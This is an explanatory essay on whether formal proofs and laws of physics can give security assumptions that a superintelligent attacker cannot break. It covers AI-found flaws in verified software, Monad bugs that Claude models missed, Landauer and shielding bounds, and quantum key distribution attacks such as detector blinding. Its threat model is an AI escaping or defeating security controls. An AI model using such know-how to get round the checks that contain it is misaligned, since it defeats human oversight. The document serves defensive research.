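A brief search of preprints and the web on 5 December 2026 found no case of an AI system discovering a new physical effect that leaks information or corrupts a computation. A search for AI-discovered flaws in formally verified cryptographic libraries also found none.

AI systems have found flaws in cryptographic software that lacks security proofs. In *Chai*, Villa, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how different libraries handle the same security task and used AI to investigate the differences. They found a critical flaw in a library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found weaknesses in software for TLS and SSH, but Carlini and colleagues attribute all of them to implementation mistakes. None resembles the 2023 attack on SSH, which exploited a false assumption in a proof.

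Research on side channels has mostly made known kinds of attack easier to carry out. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, concludes that agents lower the expertise and cost such attacks require. It describes a system called AgentSCA, in which a language model reads a description of the hardware, writes a script to probe it, and improves the script using statistics from each round of measurements. *ProcReverser* (2026), from November, uses several agents to work out a processor's hidden design from the outside. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), published in May, says the use of language models to discover side channels had "not been systematically studied". The lack of discoveries may therefore be because few people have tried.

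Meanwhile, people kept finding hardware flaws. Theobald's *StackWarp* (2026) reports that Ruiyi Zhang, a researcher at the German centre CISPA, found a way around the protection that AMD processors give to virtual machines in the cloud. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) describes research that got past defences Intel and AMD had added against Spectre. Researchers may well have used AI in such work, but that is different from an AI finding the flaw.

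### Flaws that the models missed

The most informative failure comes from Category Labs, which develops Monad, a blockchain (a shared ledger of transactions). Monad accepts transactions before it carries out the previous few, so it has to use a slightly outdated balance to check whether a sender can pay the fee. To make this safe, it normally reserves 10 units of currency in each account for fees. In July 2025 the company spent four person-weeks proving that the sender of every accepted transaction could pay its fee.

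That proof was about a model of the design, and the programmers wrote the code afterwards. Another team had just changed how the program reads balances when it runs transactions in parallel, but had not explained the change well, and the new code did not account for it. With unlucky timing, a transaction could not pay its fee, and a computer on Monad's test network crashed. This was a gap between the model and reality, though one entirely within software.

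In June 2026 the company gave the faulty code and the design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which failed to find the bug in repeated trials. The company then gave the model a formal specification of what the function should do. The model first sketched a mistaken proof that the code was correct. When the company asked it outright for a counterexample, it found the bug.

Claude also missed an error that the company found while trying to prove some C++ code correct, even though the prompt asked about errors of this type. The code read past the end of one 32-byte array into the next. The two arrays are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard lets a compiler assume that programs never read from one array into another this way, so the compiler may produce code that gives wrong answers. In an early design document, Claude overlooked a fairly simple mistake but found a subtler one.

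Category Labs, which is committed to formal verification, ran only a few trials and says they are too few for firm conclusions. Still, they suggest that a precise statement of what should be true helps a model find where it is false. This helps attackers too, because a project that publishes its specification and assumptions, as seL4 does, gives their AI the same kind of statement to check.

### From present systems to a superintelligence

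The flaws with some connection to a proof fall into these kinds:

| Flaw | Who or what found it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lean runtime overflow | A Claude agent with fuzzers | Trusted computing base |
| lean-zip archive crash | The same agent | Specification error |
| Lean string function | Trail of Bits, using GPT-5.6 | Trusted computing base |
| Lean kernel, first July bug | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Trusted computing base, letting proof errors through |
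| Lean kernel, second July bug | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Trusted computing base, letting proof errors through |
| Monad balance check | A crash on a test network | Model-reality gap |

A superintelligence could presumably find everything that these systems found, if only by running them. Their failures are much weaker evidence of what it would miss. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed another faulty Monad design and missed the error. Opus 4.8 found it in June, although the company can't rule out that its earlier work had reached the newer model's training data. Carlini and colleagues report a larger improvement in turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

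The results therefore give good support to the weak conclusion that defenders can't count on a long delay. This is clearest for gaps that an attacker can find in code or documents. For example, the overflow in Lean's runtime had been in every version of Lean 4, and an agent found it in a weekend.

These results are harder to extend to physical gaps. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool confirms them almost perfectly, so a model can try thousands of ideas and the tool immediately shows which ones work. Every successful search in the table was also in software, where running a test takes almost no effort. A search for unknown effects in a chip has neither advantage, as Fogh's misleading test for Meltdown showed.

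A better experiment would adapt the known-bug test that MacDonald and colleagues used. Researchers who had found a physical flaw but not yet published it could give an AI system the same chips and instruments, and see whether and how quickly it found the flaw. Success would be direct evidence that AI can find physical gaps, while failure would show only that the flaw was beyond that system, with that equipment, in the time it had.

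## Can the laws of physics provide assumptions that no intelligence can break?

If attackers keep getting better at finding false assumptions, defenders will want some assumptions that can't be false. The best candidates are assumptions based on the laws of physics. A superintelligence might find a bug that every programmer missed, but it can't send a signal faster than light if nothing can. For such an assumption to protect a real device, people must have the law right, and the law must restrict the device tightly enough to stop an attack.

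### The Core Theory

Omohundro defended this approach in 2024, in the discussion of Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification. Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that people do have complete rules for the fundamental physics of ordinary conditions. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who calls these rules the Core Theory. The Core Theory consists of the Standard Model, which describes all known particles and every force except gravity, and general relativity, which describes gravity.

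*The World of Everyday Experience, In One Equation* (2013), a post on Carroll's blog Preposterous Universe, claims that "the laws underlying the physics of everyday life are completely understood". It fits these laws, known as the Core Theory, into a single equation. The equation gives the amplitude of any change from one configuration to another, and physicists calculate the change's probability from that amplitude. Carroll claims only that no experiment under everyday conditions will overturn the Core Theory, not that people can predict everything in daily life or that physics is nearly finished.

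Omohundro takes everyday conditions to mean energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts and gravity weaker than it is near black holes and neutron stars. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt, so an electron in a one-volt computer chip gains about one. A chemical bond involves less than 10. *Quantum Gravity at Low Energies* (2021) draws a similar boundary. Physicists have no quantum theory of gravity comparable to their theories of the other forces, but no known observation requires one outside exotic cases such as the inside of a black hole or the very early universe.

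A security proof can assume the Core Theory as long as the device it describes stays within the range where the theory has been tested. An attacker would have to push the device outside that range to make the assumption false, and defenders can use the theory to calculate how much time and energy that would take.

The attacker's difficulty would be concentrating 10¹¹ electronvolts in a single particle. The total energy is small, only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, or about a tenth of the energy of a mosquito in flight. The Large Hadron Collider produces collisions of 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts, but it needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to do so. A program confined to a one-volt chip has nothing comparable.

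One sceptic in the discussion pointed out that cosmic rays sometimes have enough energy. Omohundro answered that most carry between 10⁶ and 10⁹ electronvolts. In 1991 a detector recorded one with 3.2 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, or about 51 joules, but such particles are very rare and would be extremely difficult for an attacker to make. Ordinary cosmic rays can also flip bits in memory through known physics, so a good model of the device has to include this effect.

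Omohundro concedes that a superintelligence might discover a deeper theory than the Core Theory. He therefore wants people to design systems that they can update as knowledge improves, and that preferably detect attempts to push them outside the range where their models hold. In the long run, he thinks humanity would have to restrict the ability to create things like black holes until people fully understand the physics.

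Updates would create a new target, because whatever approves them becomes part of the trusted computing base. An attacker who could forge an update could break the device's security without any new physics. A device that nobody can update avoids this danger but can't be repaired if one of its assumptions turns out false.

### Could ordinary matter hide unknown physics?

One commenter offered to bet, at high odds, that some common everyday experience depends on physics that people don't yet understand. Sceptics argued that the Core Theory doesn't satisfactorily explain dark matter or dark energy, and that neither seems to require enormous energies. They also argued that nobody can in practice calculate what the Standard Model implies for most everyday events, so nobody would know if the turbulence in a river contradicted it.

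Omohundro answers that neither dark matter nor dark energy has any measurable effect on devices on Earth. That is enough for security, provided the attacker can't find a way to increase the effect.

The worry about turbulence is harder to dismiss, but the history of Newton's theory of gravity supports it less than a sceptic suggested. The sceptic said the theory's small errors looked like noise in the measurements until Einstein supplied a better theory. But Urbain Le Verrier showed in 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers knew about the discrepancy for 56 years before Einstein explained it.

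Precise experiments on simple systems also limit what undiscovered physics could do in complicated ones. A commenter who had worked on molecular simulation gave several examples. Two very different ways of measuring the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, agree to about one part in 10⁸. The charges of the electron and the proton are equal and opposite to within one part in 10²¹. For atoms with two electrons, theory and experiment agree to within a few parts per million, although one comparison differed by 1.7 times the stated uncertainty. It would be very hard to invent a new force that noticeably affects a large collection of atoms but doesn't show up in any of these measurements.

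A rough calculation shows why an undiscovered heavy particle would matter so little. Suppose it has mass M and interacts about as strongly as electromagnetism does. Compared with electromagnetism, its effect on a process in which particles exchange momentum q is typically about

(q / M)²,

with both quantities in electronvolts. In a light atom, q is a few thousand. If M is 10¹², the effect is around 10⁻¹⁷ as large as the ordinary one. A much lighter particle could escape this argument, but only if it interacted so weakly that precise experiments had missed it.

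This is very strong evidence that the laws are right for anything that happens inside a computer. It isn't a proof, and the sceptics are correct that nobody has tested the theory directly on most large objects. But an attack that relied on new physics inside an ordinary chip would have to contradict some of the best-tested results in science.

### The laws may be right and the model wrong

A security proof about a physical device also assumes that its model of the device includes every effect an attacker could use. Carroll's argument doesn't support that assumption, and he doesn't say it does. Rowhammer, for example, violated no known law of physics, but it made the usual model of computer memory false.

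The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose can guarantee that forbidden programs won't run only if a factory has made thousands of components correctly and the designers have understood how those components affect one another. Laws of physics don't depend on manufacturing or design, yet Tegmark and Omohundro write that, from the software's point of view, the hardware's guarantees would be like laws of physics, so running a forbidden program would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. In a later comment, Omohundro himself stresses that a vulnerability in a component at any level can spread to other parts of a system.

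In principle, someone could derive the second claim from the first, because the Core Theory and a complete description of a chip's atoms would determine the probability of everything the chip could do. In practice, the calculation is far too large. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, can require 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence would also have to approximate, though a quantum computer might let it do so much more accurately than people can now.

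The commenters argued over this using the example of ice. One claimed that somebody who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how water behaves under pressure, where it forms exotic ices such as ice VII. The commenter with experience of molecular simulation replied that a computer with unlimited power would calculate the right freezing point from the Standard Model alone.

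Research on ice gives some support to each. According to Chemistry World's *Machine learning shows how van der Waals forces help explain watery wonders*, Tobias Morawietz and his colleagues used machine learning to simulate the interactions between water molecules. They believe they were the first to calculate the melting point of ice accurately from quantum mechanics. But people had known it for centuries, so the researchers could tell when their approximations had succeeded.

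Experiments still produce surprises. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports on researchers who squeezed water in a diamond device to study how it changes phase. At that pressure, water's most stable form is ice VI, but their sample became ice XXI, a form they had not set out to find, and then ice VII. A simulation has also predicted two more kinds of ice that nobody has yet found, so calculation can sometimes get ahead of experiment.

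None of these discoveries required a new law, and neither did a biological one described in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Researchers recently found genetic material in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does. A modeller who knew every law that governs RNA could still have left this material out of a model of the gut.

The Core Theory rules out attacks that use unknown physics, but those are the least likely way for a security model to fail. Models most often fail because their designers overlooked an effect of known physics, and the Core Theory may even help an attacker predict such effects.

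### Bounding the error of an approximation

Tegmark and Omohundro propose making the approximations part of the proof. Engineers already treat physical devices as computations, for instance when they describe a voltage as a 0 or a 1. Tegmark and Omohundro ask researchers to bound the error in each such description and convert that bound into a limit on what the device can do. They want to extend this to locks, motors and DNA synthesisers as well as chips. As a useful first step, they suggest formalising the series of approximations that physicists already use, in which one theory simplifies another.

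The commenters disagreed about whether people understand those approximations well enough. The supporter of Carroll's view argued that physicists know what they leave out at each stage and can do a more accurate calculation to check when needed. An opponent replied that real approximations are much more local. People who work on optical fibre, friction and semiconductors each make different simplifications, and they often connect the levels by measuring something rather than deriving it.

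Semiconductors show that researchers can be honest about an approximation without being able to prove how large its error is. Every semiconductor has a band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can move freely and carry current. For decades the only practical way to calculate band gaps from basic physics gave answers that were too small. For silicon, the common versions of the method give about half the measured value. Researchers knew this and did not adjust the method to hide it, which suggests that they were honest about their approximations. But they knew the size of the error because they had measured the gap, not because they had proved a bound on the error.

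A simple formula shows which devices suit the proposal. Suppose a model adds an error of at most ε at every step, and the device multiplies any existing error by at most L. After *n* steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If L is 2, the bound after 30 steps is about a billion times ε, and the prediction is useless. If L is ½, the total error never exceeds 2ε, however long the device runs. Digital circuits are like the second case because a gate that receives a slightly low voltage for a 1 outputs the full voltage, so small errors die away.

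The opponent had observed that engineers overdesign their products to damp the effects they can't model well. The opponent meant this as a criticism, but it also describes how to make a device whose errors people can bound. Such a device has to be simple, and it would probably be slower or larger than its competitors. Brains and weather systems amplify small differences, so this method is much less likely to yield proofs about them.

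Even for a well-damped device, someone must find an ε that holds under attack, which is as hard as finding the error rate in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would make the assumptions behind that figure explicit and probably much smaller, but some would remain.

### Limits without simulation

Another commenter objected that nobody can predict a complicated system far into the future, since even three bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically. Omohundro answered that a proof needn't predict the exact path. His example was a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. Its energy,

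E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

stays constant, where *v* is its speed and *x* its distance from rest. Since ½mv² can't be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2E/k), and we know this without calculating where the weight will be at any moment.

If a spring has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and the energy is 0.05 joules, the weight on it always stays within 10 centimetres of its rest position. An attacker could push the weight, which would break the assumption that its energy is constant. But if the attacker can supply at most one milliwatt for 150 seconds, the pushes add at most 0.15 joules, so the limit becomes 20 centimetres. This limit holds for every sequence of pushes within those bounds, including ones that nobody has thought of.

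Conservation laws are attractive for security because a defender can track what goes in and what comes out instead of searching through all possible attacks, in line with Yudkowsky's second condition for a rich domain. The calculation still assumes that the attacker has no other source of energy and that the spring keeps the same stiffness when stretched, which is an assumption about a component.

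How much protection such a limit gives depends on the numbers. The next three examples are about secrecy, where the mathematics is especially clear.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a method of encryption that remains secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The sender and receiver share a key, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of the key:

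C = M ⊕ K,

where ⊕, as before, gives a 1 when two bits differ. The receiver combines C with K again to recover M.

Suppose the attacker intercepts 0110. If the key was 1100, the message was 1010. If the key was 0011, the message was 0101. For every possible four-bit message, exactly one key would have produced 0110, and all the keys are equally likely. The intercepted bits therefore reveal only the message's length, even to a superintelligence. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949.

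That theorem belongs to mathematics. Physics comes in with the assumptions, of which there are four:

- The key is perfectly random.
- Only the sender and receiver know it.
- It is at least as long as the message.
- They never use any part of it twice.

If two messages share a key, the attacker can combine the two encrypted versions, and the key cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union produced some duplicate pages of key, and American codebreakers eventually used the repetition to read part of its secret messages.

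A small defect in the randomness does less damage. Suppose each bit of the key is 0 with probability 51 per cent instead of 50, independently of the others. The encrypted message can then reveal at most about 0.00029 bits of information for each bit sent, or about 289 bits in a million-bit message. This is the kind of error bound Tegmark and Omohundro want, but it holds only if the defect is no worse than assumed. An attacker who had tampered with the generator might predict every bit of the key.

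Physics can supply randomness, because according to quantum mechanics some measurements have unpredictable results. But an attacker could still target a real generator's electronics, or the key while people transport and store it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest fitting devices that hold secrets with sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and other signs of tampering, and having the devices erase their keys when a sensor is triggered. They acknowledge that an attacker could set off the sensors deliberately to disable the device.

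The pad also leaves messages open to alteration. If an attacker flips a bit of C, the same bit of M flips when the receiver decrypts it. Someone who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can change it without reading the rest. Preventing this requires a separate method, and some such methods are also secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power if the two sides share enough extra key.

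The one-time pad comes close to providing an assumption that no intelligence can break, but only for a narrow property. It replaces the problem of protecting a message with that of protecting an equally long key.

### Trying every key

Most encryption uses one short key, typically 128 or 256 bits, to protect any number of messages. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted version can try every key until one fits. Physics appears to limit this kind of search.

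In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a computer erases just one bit for every key it tries, searching all 2¹²⁸ keys takes about 10¹⁸ joules, and searching all 2²⁵⁶ takes about 3 × 10⁵⁶.

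A one-gigawatt power station would produce 10¹⁸ joules in about 31 years. A wealthy country could supply that much energy to find one key, so Landauer's limit doesn't put 128-bit keys out of reach. They are safe from this search today because real computers use far more energy per key than the minimum, but a superintelligence might improve the technology.

The figure for 256-bit keys looks conclusive by comparison. Obtaining 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules would require converting the entire mass of nearly two billion Suns into energy. Cooling the computer to 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, would reduce the energy needed only a hundredfold.

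But the limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can try each key without erasing any. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps and then run them backwards to clear its memory. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such a machine. Nobody has built one that comes close to searching for keys this way, and a real one would lose energy to noise and friction, but those are engineering difficulties. A proof that relied only on Landauer's principle would have to allow for such a machine.

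Another law, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, limits how quickly a quantum system with a given energy can move from one distinguishable state to another. If we count all the energy in the mass of a one-kilogram computer, the maximum is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. At one step per key, the computer would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try all the 256-bit keys. A computer with the mass of the Earth would need only 36 seconds. No one knows how to build such a computer, and it would probably resemble an explosion. But the theorem doesn't rule it out, so a defender who wants to do so needs a further assumption about what an attacker could build.

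Quantum computers also reduce the number of steps needed to find a key. Grover's algorithm finds the right one among 2ⁿ possibilities in about 0.785 × 2ⁿᐟ² steps. The table shows the energy required at 300 K if each step erased one bit.

| Key length | Trying every key | Grover's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10¹⁸ joules | 0.04 joules |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | 8 × 10¹⁷ joules |

The true minimum could be lower than the last column shows, because the algorithm's steps are reversible. In practice, an attack would need more than the column shows, because each step has to run the whole cipher and correcting a quantum computer's errors erases information.

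Time is a bigger obstacle than energy for Grover's algorithm, because each step depends on the one before. At one step per nanosecond, a search for a 128-bit key would take about 460 years and a search for a 256-bit key about 8 × 10²¹ years. Dividing the keys among a million machines would make the search only a thousand times faster. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if the only way to learn about a key is to try it.

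The security depends on that condition. An attacker may be able to use a cipher's internal structure to avoid most of the search. For example, the old cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, and trying them all at Landauer's limit would take about as much energy as an electric heater uses in 20 minutes. But a puzzle-solver with a pencil can break it without that search, because *e* is the most common letter in English and the cipher preserves how often each letter appears.

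Nobody has proved that modern ciphers lack a shortcut. Cryptographers have studied AES, the most widely used cipher, since the late 1990s and found nothing much faster than trying every key. This is good evidence that no shortcut exists, but it remains a conjecture. If a superintelligence found one, the table's figures for the energy needed to try every key would still be correct, but the attacker could break the cipher with far less.

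### Leakage through a shield

For the third example, suppose a computer in a metal box uses one watt of power, and a program running on it tries to send a secret to a receiver outside. The box weakens radio waves by 100 decibels, so only one part in 10¹⁰ of their power gets through.

A receiver has to pick out the signal from thermal noise, the random electrical disturbance present in everything warmer than absolute zero. Shannon showed that the greatest rate at which anyone can reliably send information through such noise is

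R = B log₂(1 + S / kTB),

where S is the signal power that reaches the receiver and B is the range of frequencies in use, in hertz. As B increases, R approaches

S / (kT ln 2).

The denominator is the same quantity as in Landauer's limit. Here S is 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so at 300 K the maximum is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about seven nanoseconds and a terabyte of data in under four minutes.

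Any finite amount of shielding leaves the maximum rate above zero. To reduce it to one bit a second, the box would have to weaken the signal by about 205 decibels, or a factor of 3.5 × 10²⁰, and an attacker could still receive a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes.

These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker would send much less data. The calculation assumes that the program can turn all of the computer's power into a signal, that the receiver catches everything that leaks out, and that both sides use perfect coding over an unlimited range of frequencies. Restricting the range to one gigahertz lowers the maximum to about 4.7 × 10⁹ bits a second, and restricting it to one megahertz lowers it to about 1.5 × 10⁷. A defender can't count on these restrictions without further assumptions about the equipment on both sides of the box.

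Some of the calculation's other assumptions favour the defender, which is more worrying. The formula for thermal noise fails at frequencies well above 6 × 10¹² hertz, and at the frequencies of visible light there is hardly any thermal noise to hide the signal. A cooled receiver may add less noise than the calculation assumes. The 100 decibels must also apply to every route out of the box, including power cables, cooling pipes, sound, and any slow change in how much electricity the computer draws.

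Low frequencies are especially hard to shield against. A solid copper wall about 1.5 millimetres thick absorbs 205 decibels at one megahertz, but at 50 hertz the same absorption takes about 22 centimetres. A steady magnetic field passes through copper of any thickness. Metal also does not stop gravity or neutrinos. In 2012 a team at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, used a beam of neutrinos to send a short message through 240 metres of earth at about 0.1 bits a second. This took an accelerator and a very large detector, so no laptop could do the same. Still, a model that includes only electromagnetic leaks would be incomplete.

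### When a true bound is too loose

The shielding bound is based on well-tested physics and holds for any intelligence that meets its conditions. But for a box with 100 decibels of attenuation, it doesn't rule out the theft of the entire secret almost at once. The energy bound for 128-bit keys has the same weakness.

A defender can tighten the shielding bound, usually by adding assumptions. For example, if the program could turn only a microwatt into a signal, the maximum rate through the same box would fall from 3.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a second to about 35,000. But the microwatt figure comes from measurements of how the computer behaves, and a clever program might find an instruction sequence that radiates more. Limiting the computer's power supply is safer, since the bound then relies on conservation of energy, which holds whatever the program does, though the computer will also do less work.

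Designers can instead make the permitted leak harmless, so that the shield doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a box keeps every leak below one bit a second, and the computer inside replaces its 256-bit key with a fresh random one every minute. While a key is in use, the attacker can learn at most about 60 bits of information about it, which leaves roughly 2¹⁹⁶ possibilities to search. The computer must erase old keys completely, and messages recorded earlier must not become readable if an old key escapes later.

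Someone would still have to check that the box weakens signals by 205 decibels. A one-watt test signal would come out weaker than the thermal noise in a band one hertz wide, so the tester would need a much stronger transmitter or a long measurement at each frequency. They would also have to test the door, seams and cables, and retest them as the metal aged.

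## How well has security based on physics held up against attack?

Quantum key distribution (QKD) creates the shared secret keys that a one-time pad needs by sending light, usually one photon at a time. QKD is the best test of security based on physics, because theorists derived its security from quantum mechanics, companies have sold it since the early 2000s, and researchers have attacked the products.

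### Why an eavesdropper leaves errors

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed the best-known scheme in 1984. The sender, Alice, encodes each random bit in the polarisation of a photon, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. She chooses at random between two codes, called bases. In the first, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the second, one diagonal means 0 and the other means 1.

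The receiver, Bob, also picks a basis at random for each photon. If it matches Alice's, he gets her bit, and if not, his result is random. Afterwards they announce their bases publicly and keep only the bits where their bases matched.

An eavesdropper, Eve, doesn't know the basis while the photon is in the fibre. Quantum mechanics prevents her from copying a photon in an unknown state, and measuring it in one basis destroys any information encoded in the other. Suppose she measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement. She picks the wrong basis half the time, and half of those mistakes give Bob the wrong bit, so about a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of them, the chance of seeing no errors is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

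Eve can cause fewer errors by learning less. The security proofs set an upper bound on how much she can know at any given error rate, and Alice and Bob shorten their key by enough to make her knowledge useless. *Security of device-independent quantum key distribution protocols* (Primaatmaja, Goh and colleagues, 2022) points out that the result holds even if Eve has unlimited computing power, so no new algorithm can threaten it.

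According to *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* (2026), QKD security proofs assume that quantum theory is complete as well as correct, since Eve might exploit behaviour that an incomplete theory leaves out. Alice and Bob also need good random numbers, trustworthy computers, and a public channel on which Eve can't impersonate them. They usually secure that channel with a short key they already share, so in practice QKD lengthens a secret key rather than creating the first one. The original kind of proof also assumes that the light sources and detectors behave as specified.

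### Blinded detectors

That last assumption was false for two commercial systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* that an outsider could control the detectors in both.

Both systems used avalanche photodiodes. At a high voltage, a single photon triggers a large current in the diode, which the electronics register as a click. At a lower voltage, the diode works as an ordinary light meter, producing a current proportional to the light that reaches it. Bright light sent down the fibre kept the detectors in this second state, in which they missed single photons and clicked only for strong pulses.

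Eve could then measure Alice's photons herself and send Bob a strong pulse for each result. If Bob chose the same basis as Eve, the whole pulse reached one detector and made it click. If he chose the other basis, the pulse split between two detectors and neither half was strong enough to cause a click. Bob therefore recorded only the bits Eve had sent, without the errors that should have exposed her. Half the pulses produced no click, which wasn't suspicious because a normal system loses most of its photons.

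The attack worked within the laws of physics. The proofs described a receiver that measures single photons, and Bob's receiver had stopped doing so. Lydersen and colleagues exploited this gap between model and reality ten years after Peter Shor and John Preskill published a well-known proof that the 1984 scheme was secure. Lydersen's team showed that they could control the detectors but didn't build a complete eavesdropping device for either product. Other researchers had already run one on a 290-metre experimental link.

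The vulnerability wasn't easy to repair. A resistor caused much of the fall in voltage, but removing it from the ID Quantique system would not have helped, because brighter light also heated the diode enough to blind it. Lydersen and colleagues suggested putting a light meter at Bob's entrance, but warned that the security proof would have to include its readings and that Eve's pulses might be too faint for it to detect. ID Quantique added countermeasures. Ten years after the original attack, *Hacking single-photon avalanche detector in quantum key distribution via pulse illumination* (2020) described a way to blind a detector without setting off a monitor designed to catch that attack, though the new method caused some errors.

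### Letting the enemy do the measuring

A better response was to stop trusting detectors. Lo, Curty and Qi (2011), in *Measurement device independent quantum key distribution*, proposed that Alice and Bob both send light to a station between them run by Charlie, who measures the two signals together. In the basis that Alice and Bob use for the key, a successful result means that their bits are different. Alice can then work out Bob's bit from her own, but Charlie can't tell which of them has the 0.

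Charlie, who makes the measurements, may himself be the eavesdropper, Eve. If he measures something else or lies about the result, errors show up when Alice and Bob compare a sample of their bits. The security proof therefore needs no description of the detectors, and the scheme closes every detector side channel, "existing and yet to be discovered". A defender facing a superintelligence would want this, because nobody has to list the detector flaws in advance.

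Alice and Bob must still trust their light sources and shield their laboratories. Lo and colleagues considered this a minor drawback because people can test a source in a protected room, and a refined proof allows for some imperfections. But a source can also leak information, for example when Eve shines light into it and learns its settings from the reflection. *Practical Quantum Key Distribution Secure Against Side-Channels* (2020) observed that no earlier proof had covered every side channel a practical system might have, and proposed a protocol meant to cover every side channel at the transmitters.

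### Judging devices by their results

Device-independent QKD goes further. Alice and Bob treat the quantum devices as sealed boxes that Eve may have built. They test the boxes with a game and use the results to decide whether to trust the key.

In each round, Alice's box receives a random bit x and returns a bit a, while Bob's receives y and returns b. The boxes win if their answers differ when x and y are both 1 and agree otherwise. Boxes with prearranged answers can win at most 75 per cent of the time, for instance by always answering 0. Boxes that share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time, because measurements of the particles are correlated in a way that no prearranged answers can match.

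If Eve knew in advance how the boxes would answer every question, their answers would be prearranged and they couldn't beat 75 per cent. A higher score therefore limits what she can know, however the boxes work. Physicists usually convert the winning probability w into S = 8w − 4, which runs from 2 for the best prearranged answers to 2√2, about 2.83, for the best quantum ones. With unlimited data, a standard formula gives the number of secret bits per key-making round as

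r = 1 − h(Q) − h(½ + ½√((S/2)² − 1)),

where Q is the share of key bits on which Alice and Bob disagree, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The middle term is the cost of correcting errors. The last term is the most that Eve can know, which is a whole bit when S is 2 and nothing when S is 2√2.

The first experiments came in 2022. A team at Oxford used trapped ions to produce 95,628 secret bits in about eight hours over 3.5 metres of fibre. A group in Munich using single atoms and one in China using entangled photons reached a few hundred metres, but neither collected nearly enough data to produce a key.

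In February 2026 two teams, both including the physicist Jian-Wei Pan, reported keys over about 10 kilometres. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks*, used trapped ions and measured S as 2.576 and Q as 3.6 per cent. On the formula above, Eve could know up to 0.45 of each bit and error correction uses another 0.22, which leaves about 0.33. But they had only 405,145 entangled pairs, so the allowance for statistical uncertainty took up nearly all of the remainder and left 1,917 bits.

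*Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting 1.2 million pairs and estimates that about 135,300 bits of key could be extracted from them. A newer proof technique yielded more than three times as much key as an older one would have from the same data, but the average rate was still only 0.06 bits a second, or one 256-bit key every 71 minutes.

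In September 2026, Meiers, Haen and colleagues replaced one of the two atoms with a photon that Bob measures directly, which simplifies his equipment (*An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*). They used the same data to tune and evaluate their analysis, so they do not claim device-independent security.

| Experiment | Fibre | Result | Enough data for a secure key? |
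|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2022 | 3.5 m | 95,628 bits in 8 hours | Yes |
| Munich, 2022 | 700 m | Positive rate | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 km | 1,917 bits in 386 hours | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 km | About 135,300 bits in 624 hours | Yes |
| Meiers and colleagues | 25 km | Estimated 69 bits | No |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 km | Positive rate | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 101 km | Positive rate | No |

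Steve Rolston, a physicist at the University of Maryland who was not involved in the work, told VietTimes in *Trung Quốc đạt khả năng truyền thông lượng tử* that the single-atom result was a big advance but the key rate was very low. He added that fibre wound on spools in a laboratory isn't exposed to the vibration and temperature changes of a real network.

### What the sealed boxes still need

Device-independent proofs assume that the boxes receive random questions, that each answers without information about the other's question, and that no secrets leave the laboratories. Placing the boxes far enough apart could guarantee the second condition, because no signal can travel faster than light. In the single-atom experiment, the boxes were in the same laboratory, and reading an atom took 5 milliseconds, during which light travels 1,500 kilometres. Lu and colleagues have also demonstrated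 a 35-microsecond readout, which would reduce the necessary separation to a little over 10 kilometres.

Distance would not stop a box from sending its answers to Eve after the round, so the laboratories need shielding anyway. The inner workings of the devices then matter again, because reading an atom makes it glow, and that light could escape down the fibre and reveal the result. Lu and colleagues opened the optical path for only 200 nanoseconds in each attempt and added filters that pass less than one part in 10⁷ of the stray light, so their security depends on the filters working.

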